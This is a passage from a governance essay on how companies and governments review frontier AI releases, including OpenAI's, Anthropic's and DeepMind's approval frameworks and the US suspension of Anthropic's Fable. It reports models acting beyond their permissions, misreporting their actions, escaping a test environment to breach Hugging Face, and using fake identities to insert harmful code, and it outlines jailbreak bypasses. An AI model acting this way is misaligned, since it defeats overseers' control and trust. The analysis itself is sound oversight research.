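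An institution does not have to treat silence and refusal the same way. It could let a reasoned refusal stop a proposal, but send the proposal to a third body if the second does not answer by the deadline. The second body could then no longer get its way by doing nothing, and the proposer would gain little by delaying until the deadline passed.

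## Second approvals inside AI companies

At OpenAI and Anthropic, once management has approved a frontier model, the company can usually release it unless the board intervenes. Both companies have several layers of review, but neither ordinarily requires both management and the board to approve a release.

### OpenAI's advisers, managers and directors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as some it uses only internally. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it complies with newer laws in California and the European Union, but leaves the details of release decisions to the older document. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework in May, it called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

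Before a release, staff test what the model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways somebody could cause that harm, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the reports and can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or their delegate then decides.

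The advisory group's review is a consultation because the group has no veto. Management appoints its members and chair for renewable one-year terms, and the chair makes the final decision on what the group recommends. Management can accept a risk that the group warned about. It can also decide without hearing from the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster", to use the framework's term. This prevents the group from blocking a release by not responding, but it also lets management skip the group when it expects disagreement.

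The Decoder reported in 2024 that senior managers would brief the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could, along with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI dealt with its concerns. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But management doesn't need the committee's consent to release a model.

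In 2025 OpenAI made commitments about this committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were examining its plan to restructure as a business under a nonprofit's control. Fortune (2025) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the business. California's memorandum gives him the right to observe all the business board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays" of releases. The ability to request a delay is weaker than the power to impose one, which would matter in a serious dispute.

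### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, organises approval around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of all its main models together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, so a new model may not get its own. It must also publish a separate analysis of any model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

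Staff experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. This resembles a joint approval rule with two signatures, but the officer works for the company that the chief executive runs, and the procedure has no default rule for when they disagree.

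The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after this decision. The Trust is an outside body whose members hold no shares in Anthropic and which chooses some of the company's directors. Telling the Trust afterwards gives it less say than consulting it beforehand, although a board that dislikes the decision can presumably still tell management to change it.

Anthropic requires a real second approval in only one case. It may argue that its models add little danger because other developers' models would pose similar risks anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats this as additional oversight for special cases. The requirement applies where a company is most likely to talk itself into a release.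 But the people who write and approve the report largely determine whether the argument counts as major, so they can avoid the extra vote by relying on a different argument.

OpenAI's framework contains a similar argument but does not require the extra vote. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the rival's release and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

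Changes that Anthropic (2026) made in April gave the Trust some powers over evidence. It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. But the board only has to consult the Trust when Anthropic changes the policy itself.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes a second approval. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several councils inside Google could do this review.

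Outsiders can learn less about how second approvals work at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among the companies with capability thresholds and rules for protecting model weights, but these rules do not establish who makes the final decision. If a senior executive could overrule a council's refusal, the council would be only advisory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lack independent audits and "clear decision authority".

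### The board that Microsoft allegedly bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft once reviewed risky models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor at the time and built products on its models.

Microsoft has confirmed that the board existed. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes its October 2023 statement to the British government, in which Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one would trigger a review before its first release or use in another product. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, a summary of the same statement, also describes the board's work as review before release.

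The allegations come from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from the book. It reports that in the winter of 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. The summary also reports that Altman failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

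Microsoft has confirmed that it tested a chatbot in India, but not that the test used GPT-4 or lacked a required approval. In 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" there in late 2020. Futurism described signs that Microsoft was testing its Bing chatbot in India in late 2022, when some users were already complaining about its behaviour. Futurism also wrote that a spokesperson seemed to confirm earlier testing. The phrase "earlier models" might cover the whole testing period or only its beginning.

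Even if Microsoft did use GPT-4, the test may not have broken a rule. Microsoft described the thresholds almost a year after the alleged test, and the rules may have been looser in 2022. The companies could also have disagreed about whether a limited trial counted as a release. A second approval body needs a definition of release that covers trials with real users, or a proposer can start with a trial and keep expanding it without approval.

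If the account is right, the joint board failed in two ways. Microsoft acted without the board's consent, and OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them what the board had decided. Written decisions sent straight to the directors would have fixed the second problem. The first is harder to fix, because Microsoft presumably already had a working copy of the model. In a missile silo, one officer cannot reach both keys, but nothing similar seems to have kept Microsoft from starting a test. A company could add such a barrier by having the second body hold a password that the model needs to run for outside users.

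Even a small amount of bypassing can let many more unsafe proposals through. In the running example, an independent second body cuts unsafe approvals from 20 to 4. If the proposer skips it for a random quarter of proposals, 5 unsafe proposals go through unexamined and the second body approves 3 of the other 15, for a total of 8. If the proposer correctly predicts every refusal and skips the second body only in those cases, all 20 go through.

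The partners did not always want the same thing. *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (Lokmat Times, 2023) cites a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. The report concerns a warning between the companies rather than a decision of the joint board, but it suggests that the company with the product could override its partner's doubts. Both companies also stood to gain from a successful launch, so each had a reason to overlook faults.

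### Evidence, power and interests

The table compares these second reviewers.

| Second reviewer | Evidence beyond the first body's | Power over a release | Interest in the release | Refusals on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's advisory group | Can ask for more tests and outside opinions | Advice | Employees whom management appoints | None known |
| OpenAI's board committee | Mostly briefings and reports from management | Can delay, along with the full board | Directors, whose chair is not on the business board | None known |
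| Anthropic's board and Trust | The Trust can request an outside review | Veto only if rivals' risks are a major argument | Directors oversee the business; trustees hold no shares | None known |
| Google DeepMind's internal bodies | Unclear | Approve the safety case, under the 2025 framework | Part of the company | None known |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | The companies' own tests, as far as is known | Approval needed, but allegedly bypassed | Both companies gained | Two enhancements reportedly lacked approval |

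OpenAI's committee can help to stop a release, but most of what it knows comes from the managers whose decision it is checking, so it shares any blind spots in their tests. Anthropic's Trust can get fresh evidence but usually has no veto.

OpenAI's rules allow outside evidence but don't require it, so a release could pass every stage on the company's own evidence. The advisory group "may opt" to get independent expert opinions, and the company arranges outside testing when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The May 2026 framework likewise allows OpenAI to seek the views of external experts without requiring it to.

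Even a well-informed reviewer may have trouble disputing management's conclusions, because some depend on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A second body that reads only the written assessment can check whether the reasoning is coherent, but it can't easily tell whether a different team would have reached the opposite conclusion. To find out, it would need a second team to make the judgement without seeing the first team's answer.

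Time is probably the scarcest resource. In 2024, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's committee had four members. Kolter also headed a university department, and Adam D'Angelo ran Quora. The others were Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. They can hardly repeat the company's tests, and little is public about the staff who help them. Anthropic's policy provides for regular briefings to the Trust but sets no minimum time for reading a Risk Report before a release.

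The first reviewers can be short of time too. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays a Washington Post report, describes how OpenAI compressed the model's safety testing into one week in 2024 to meet a launch date. Managers had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed employee said. These events predate the current framework, and the account comes from anonymous critics, but a careful advisory group can do little with rushed tests. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents. It is unclear whether this left fewer people doing the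 work.

### When nobody on the second body has publicly refused

OpenAI has publicly refused a release, but the refusal seems to have come from the first approval body. In September 2026 it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

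News reports disagree about what to call the decision. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says OpenAI scrapped the release but will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model. In effect, OpenAI refused one version and kept working on the faults, as should happen after a useful refusal.

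The decision is weak evidence about the board committee, which does not appear in these accounts. Management may have held Astra back because it expected the directors to object, which would be an example of the deterrent effect. Or it may have trusted its safety staff, or worried about politics. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment that summer and breached another company, Hugging Face, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

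A second body that has never refused a release may still be reviewing carefully, because the first body may have learned to fix whatever the second would object to. Suppose a careful second body in that position refuses 1 per cent of the releases it receives. It would approve 20 in a row about 82 per cent of the time, and a body that approves everything would do so every time. Twenty straight approvals therefore barely help to tell the two apart.

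The second body in the running example refuses 10 per cent of safe proposals by mistake, so it would approve 20 in a row only about 12 per cent of the time, even if the first body sent it nothing unsafe. A long run of approvals therefore suggests that the second body rarely raises false alarms, that the first body knows the second's standards very well, or that the second body isn't really examining the proposals.

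If the account of the three enhancements is correct, the joint board is the best published hint that a second body inside the industry has withheld consent. The board had approved one of the three requests, and approval for the other two may only have been pending. Even so, it was not approving everything automatically. The public learned of this from a reporter's sources more than two years later, so a missing record of refusals is weak evidence that there were none.

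A company would have to disclose what happened before the final vote for readers to distinguish deterrence from rubber-stamping. For each release, it could publish when the second body received the evidence, which tests that body requested, and what changed as a result. OpenAI could publish its advisory group's recommendation next to management's decision, so readers could see how often management overrode the group. OpenAI already promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, but its list of what it will publish doesn't specifically include the recommendation.

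Even this might not settle the matter, because a second body that deters careless work very well would have few questions left to ask. The evidence would then have to come from the first body's work. If the threat of review matters, staff would probably run extra tests or repair faults before submitting a model, and do less of this for models that the second body will not see. A company could also give the second body a practice file with known faults and report how many it found. Dates, counts and short descriptions would be enough for this evidence, so the company would not need to publish the details of a dangerous capability.

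Anthropic's policy provides one partial substitute for a public record. The company shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and its agreements with staff are not allowed to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These employees have no veto, and most presumably gain when the company does well, but their access to the reports makes a misreported approval harder to keep secret.

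### Internal auditors

Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules, and normally report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has argued that frontier developers need internal auditors, partly because they would give directors a more accurate view of the risks. He also accepted that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice.

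METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, divides work in a similar way. Some people are responsible for a risk, others oversee or support them, and a separate assurance function checks that the system works. Under the template, outside evaluators also get access to a developer's most capable models, including versions with few safety restrictions, so they can test what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

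Anthropic has adopted part of this. It reviews its own compliance regularly and commissions an outside check about once a year. The outside check covers whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. An auditor could therefore discover that a test like the one in India had skipped a required approval, but would pass a release that had followed every step even if it relied on a test that missed the danger.

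In its 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The omissions could matter a good deal, since a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but it alone judged that they all posed minimal risk.

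### Outside reviewers whom the companies invite

Outside reviewers can go further and judge whether the safety case is convincing. Under Anthropic's policy, they receive a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and comment publicly on its evidence, its reasoning and any redactions in the published version. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. These rules partly resemble the auditing reforms in Gujarat, which stopped plants from choosing or paying their own auditors. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, but the Trust has to approve them.

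The review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. A model counts as able to automate AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there are signs that AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. In other cases, Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review.

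Timing further limits what the reviewers can prevent. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism usually arrives too late to stop the release under review, though it may change the next decision or lead the company to restrict a model it has already released. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

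In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and partly trained models. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

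These assessors can produce evidence that OpenAI's management did not, while the board committee mostly cannot. They also start work before there is a release to approve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, sets out safeguards for research and internal use as well as for public release. The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so a committee that met only to approve releases would have met too late. But the assessors only advise, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

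The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. He also quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and let Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, and readers could then see that something was missing but not what it was.

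The companies' case against giving outsiders a veto rests mainly on speed and expertise. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also points out that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. OpenAI's advisory group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, and few developers would hold back every new model for that long.

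Critics reply that the companies' judgement is least trustworthy on speed. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right about Astra but calls it negligent to leave such decisions to private companies, because each gains from having the best model on the market. When Astra was delayed, some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The company leaders now accept part of the criticism. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down and submit its models to external evaluation, and Altman has endorsed the idea.

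The running example shows roughly when a binding 30-day review is worth the delay. Suppose a model will be obsolete in a year and a wrongful approval is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Delaying all 830 proposals by 30 days then does as much harm as about 68 wrongful refusals, while an independent reviewer's gain is equivalent to preventing 79. The review is therefore worthwhile only if the correlation between its errors and the first body's is below about 0.14, which is unlikely for outsiders who read the company's own test results. If a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad, an independent reviewer's gain rises to about 1,519, and the review is worthwhile even at a correlation of 0.9.

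Outside reviewers who are less expert than the first reviewers can still help if they make different mistakes. But they need enough access to run their own tests, and they need to understand how a model might behave well only because it has recognised a test. If they start while the model is still in training, they can do most of the slow work before management decides, and then check only what has changed since.

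## Governments as second reviewers of AI models

A company can turn down an outside assessor's advice, but not an order from a government with the legal power to stop a release. In June 2026 the US government used such a power against one developer, and a second developer limited a release at the government's request. Both happened within weeks of an executive order that described government review of new models as voluntary.

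### What Executive Order 14409 allows

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

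A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer, though some news reports describe them as coming before the public release.

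The order says this section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the review is advisory. Officials can examine a model and tell the developer what they found, but the order has no procedure for a disagreement, so by default the developer can go ahead. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

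However, the order did not change the government's existing legal powers, including export controls. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model has to consider that the same government can restrict the model by other means.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets. Government systems that gather sensitive details about models could also attract attackers.

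Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the agencies finished the framework for these reviews on time, on 1 August. It was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House arranged to discuss it with companies on 4 August but gave the public no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for it to be published. The big companies had read the rules, but open-source developers had largely missed the preview. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished and that companies do not have to disclose whether they take part or what the reviews find. The White House does not seem to have published it since.

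The White House could publish the procedure without publishing the tests. There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them and attackers could learn what the government looks for. But a developer that doesn't know the standard cannot easily work towards it, which weakens any deterrent effect. The NSA also both sets and applies the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this combination because nobody outside can catch a mistake. Any blind spot in the tests will affect every decision based on them.

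### Fable and Mythos, 9 June to 1 July

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners who defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

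Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The report reached officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations, according to *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with the company. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back online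 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The government has published no technical finding, so the only detailed account comes from Anthropic, the company under review. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the controls restricted capabilities that anyone could get from other models.

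Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and matching one demonstration does not prove that the method can't do more. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the bypass as asking the model to fix some code, and argues that a request for defensive work involves much of the same work as an attack. The government may also have had evidence that it could not publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it caught a wrongful approval or made a wrongful refusal.

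Anthropic did change the safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and says it blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and an older model answers those. Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own specialists did not think the old safeguards were weak, which makes a technical reason for the shutdown harder to see.

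Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for the government's testers. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily somebody could discover the method. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government agreed that a bypass existed but disagreed about whether it mattered.

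Some of the extra caution may not have lasted. Anthropic designed the safeguards of the next version, Fable 5.1, to block the same risky exchanges but allow some vulnerability discovery, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

Neither side has published an estimate of the losses from the shutdown. Users lost the models for about 19 days, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. If a model is useful for a year, 19 days is about 5 per cent of its benefit. Assuming a wrongful approval is ten times as bad as losing the whole benefit, the shutdown was worthwhile if it had more than about a one in 190 chance of preventing one. That threshold is low, but the actual chance may have been lower still if any attacker could have used another model instead. The estimate leaves out the disruption to customers who had already built the model into their work, which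 a delay before launch would have avoided.

### GPT-5.6, 25 June to 9 July

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 to offer it only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

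OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that the company planned to give 20 partners access, and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving them "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, more vaguely describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent the government a list. General release followed on 9 July.

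OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position. But the request came less than two weeks after a competitor lost its newest models, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky. An advisory reviewer can have something close to a veto if it also holds a separate power that the proposer fears. OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

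The public record does not show what the American review found or which tests officials ran during those 13 days, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published at the general release, describes repairs. The company's automated search produced a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of cyber tasks, and on none after further work. Four private testing firms began attacking the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, overlapping with the preview. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

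However, the card does not date the repairs, so readers can't tell which depended on the wait. OpenAI had already concluded in the preview's card that these models were a meaningful step up in cyber capability but fell short of its highest risk level, and it concluded the same in the July card. It had also cited its uncertainty about the tests as a reason for a phased release, so it might have held the model back for some of the 13 days without being asked.

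Nobody has published a figure for the harm from this wait either. On the same assumptions as before, a 13-day delay loses about 3.6 per cent of a model's benefit, so it was worthwhile if it had more than about a one in 280 chance of preventing a wrongful approval. The delay probably did less harm per day than the Fable shutdown, because the chosen partners could use the model and nobody else depended on it yet.

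The most worrying findings in the card came from Britain's AISI, which found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak that AISI reported, but it released the model even though AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

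Fable went offline over a narrow bypass, but GPT-5.6 reached the public a few weeks later even though its testers expected to find more universal bypasses. There may be technical reasons for treating them differently. Anthropic says that the model behind Fable was better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI's testers could see the exact policy wording and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system, which real attackers could not. OpenAI had also tried to fix the reported faults before launch. But Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Department of War. Publishing the reasons for both decisions would help settle the question.

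### Finding faults and stopping releases

AISI found faults in GPT-5.6 but had no power to stop its release, while the White House offices that got the release restricted have not published any faults. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a similar separation between testing and decision-making inside the US government. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The paper attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

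| Reviewer | What it contributed in June and July 2026 | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6 | None |
| CAISI | Tests of Fable's safeguards, with no published report | None |
| White House offices | A request to limit GPT-5.6, with no published findings | A request, which OpenAI followed |
| Commerce Department | An order based on Amazon's report, as far as is known | Export controls |

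In July 2026 Transformer reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos both listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The GPT-5.6 card supports this on cybersecurity. It lists AISI and the four private firms as outside testers of the model's safeguards, and AISI and a company called Irregular as outside testers of its hacking ability, but doesn't list CAISI for either.

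Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives less direct evidence. Four of its section titles name AISI, and those sections cover cyber capabilities, safeguard strength, the model's behaviour, and how well people can monitor its reasoning. No section title names CAISI, but the card also has a section on additional external testers, so the titles don't rule out a contribution from CAISI.

Some of CAISI's work did reach the public through an earlier card. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, released in April, included CAISI's results in biology and cybersecurity. CAISI found no broad increase in biological capabilities that could threaten national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests. Its cyber experts saw a marginal improvement over an earlier coding model. These results concern the model's capabilities, not faults in its safeguards, so they do not contradict Transformer's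 claim about the later cards.

The two institutes also emphasised different things about GPT-5.5. AISI reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself. A reader who had seen only CAISI's results would probably have been less concerned. Both institutes could be right, because they used different tests and compared the model with different predecessors. Having a second reviewer was useful here, although we can't tell from one example how independent the institutes' errors are.

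CAISI may have found faults and reported them privately, even though it was not credited. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. CAISI also had far fewer resources than AISI. In July, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

CAISI has since become less independent. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen,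 and a reviewer with more influence but less freedom to disagree would add less information.

Britain's AISI is not guaranteed access to new models either. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. A reported US request to test new models before Britain does could help explain this, but Ticong gives no reason for the decision and mentions no such request.

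Another possible explanation is an accident during AISI's tests of the previous version. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by Mythos 5. One agent used invented identities to try to get harmful code into a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations. Testing a dangerous model can therefore itself cause harm, and each additional reviewer needs secure facilities as well as good testers.

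If the United States insists on testing first, either the developer waits for two reviews in a row or Britain can test only in the time left before release. AISI can still find faults after a release, but too late for the developer to fix them before anyone exploits them. Testing at the same time would avoid both problems and keep one institute's conclusions from influencing the other's.

### Giving the review a legal basis

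The White House has since moved towards having companies check themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January. The accord adds reviewers, but the companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

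Sexton wants Congress to require a review before any frontier model goes on sale in the United States. If a model failed, the developer could not release it. The reviewer could be CAISI, with its budget raised from about $15 million a year to at least $100 million, or a licensed private auditor. The ban on releasing failed models would be a veto, even if experts rather than presidential advisers applied it. Sexton says the aim is not to give the government a standing veto, because it already has one in practice. The proposal's advantage over the June controls is that the law could set the standard in advance and require the reviewer to publish reasons.

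The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by the members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also require each frontier developer to have a licensed auditor. CAISI would license and oversee the auditors, but Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditor's recommendations. According to Sexton, auditors under a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have 72 hours to report any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development. But neither bill requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

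Auditors could add a lot of evidence if they had access throughout development, but the developer would pay them, which could bias their findings. A public body could instead assign and pay them and re-check some of their work, as in the Gujarat reforms. Private auditors may also struggle to get classified information, so they could miss dangers that an intelligence agency knows about.

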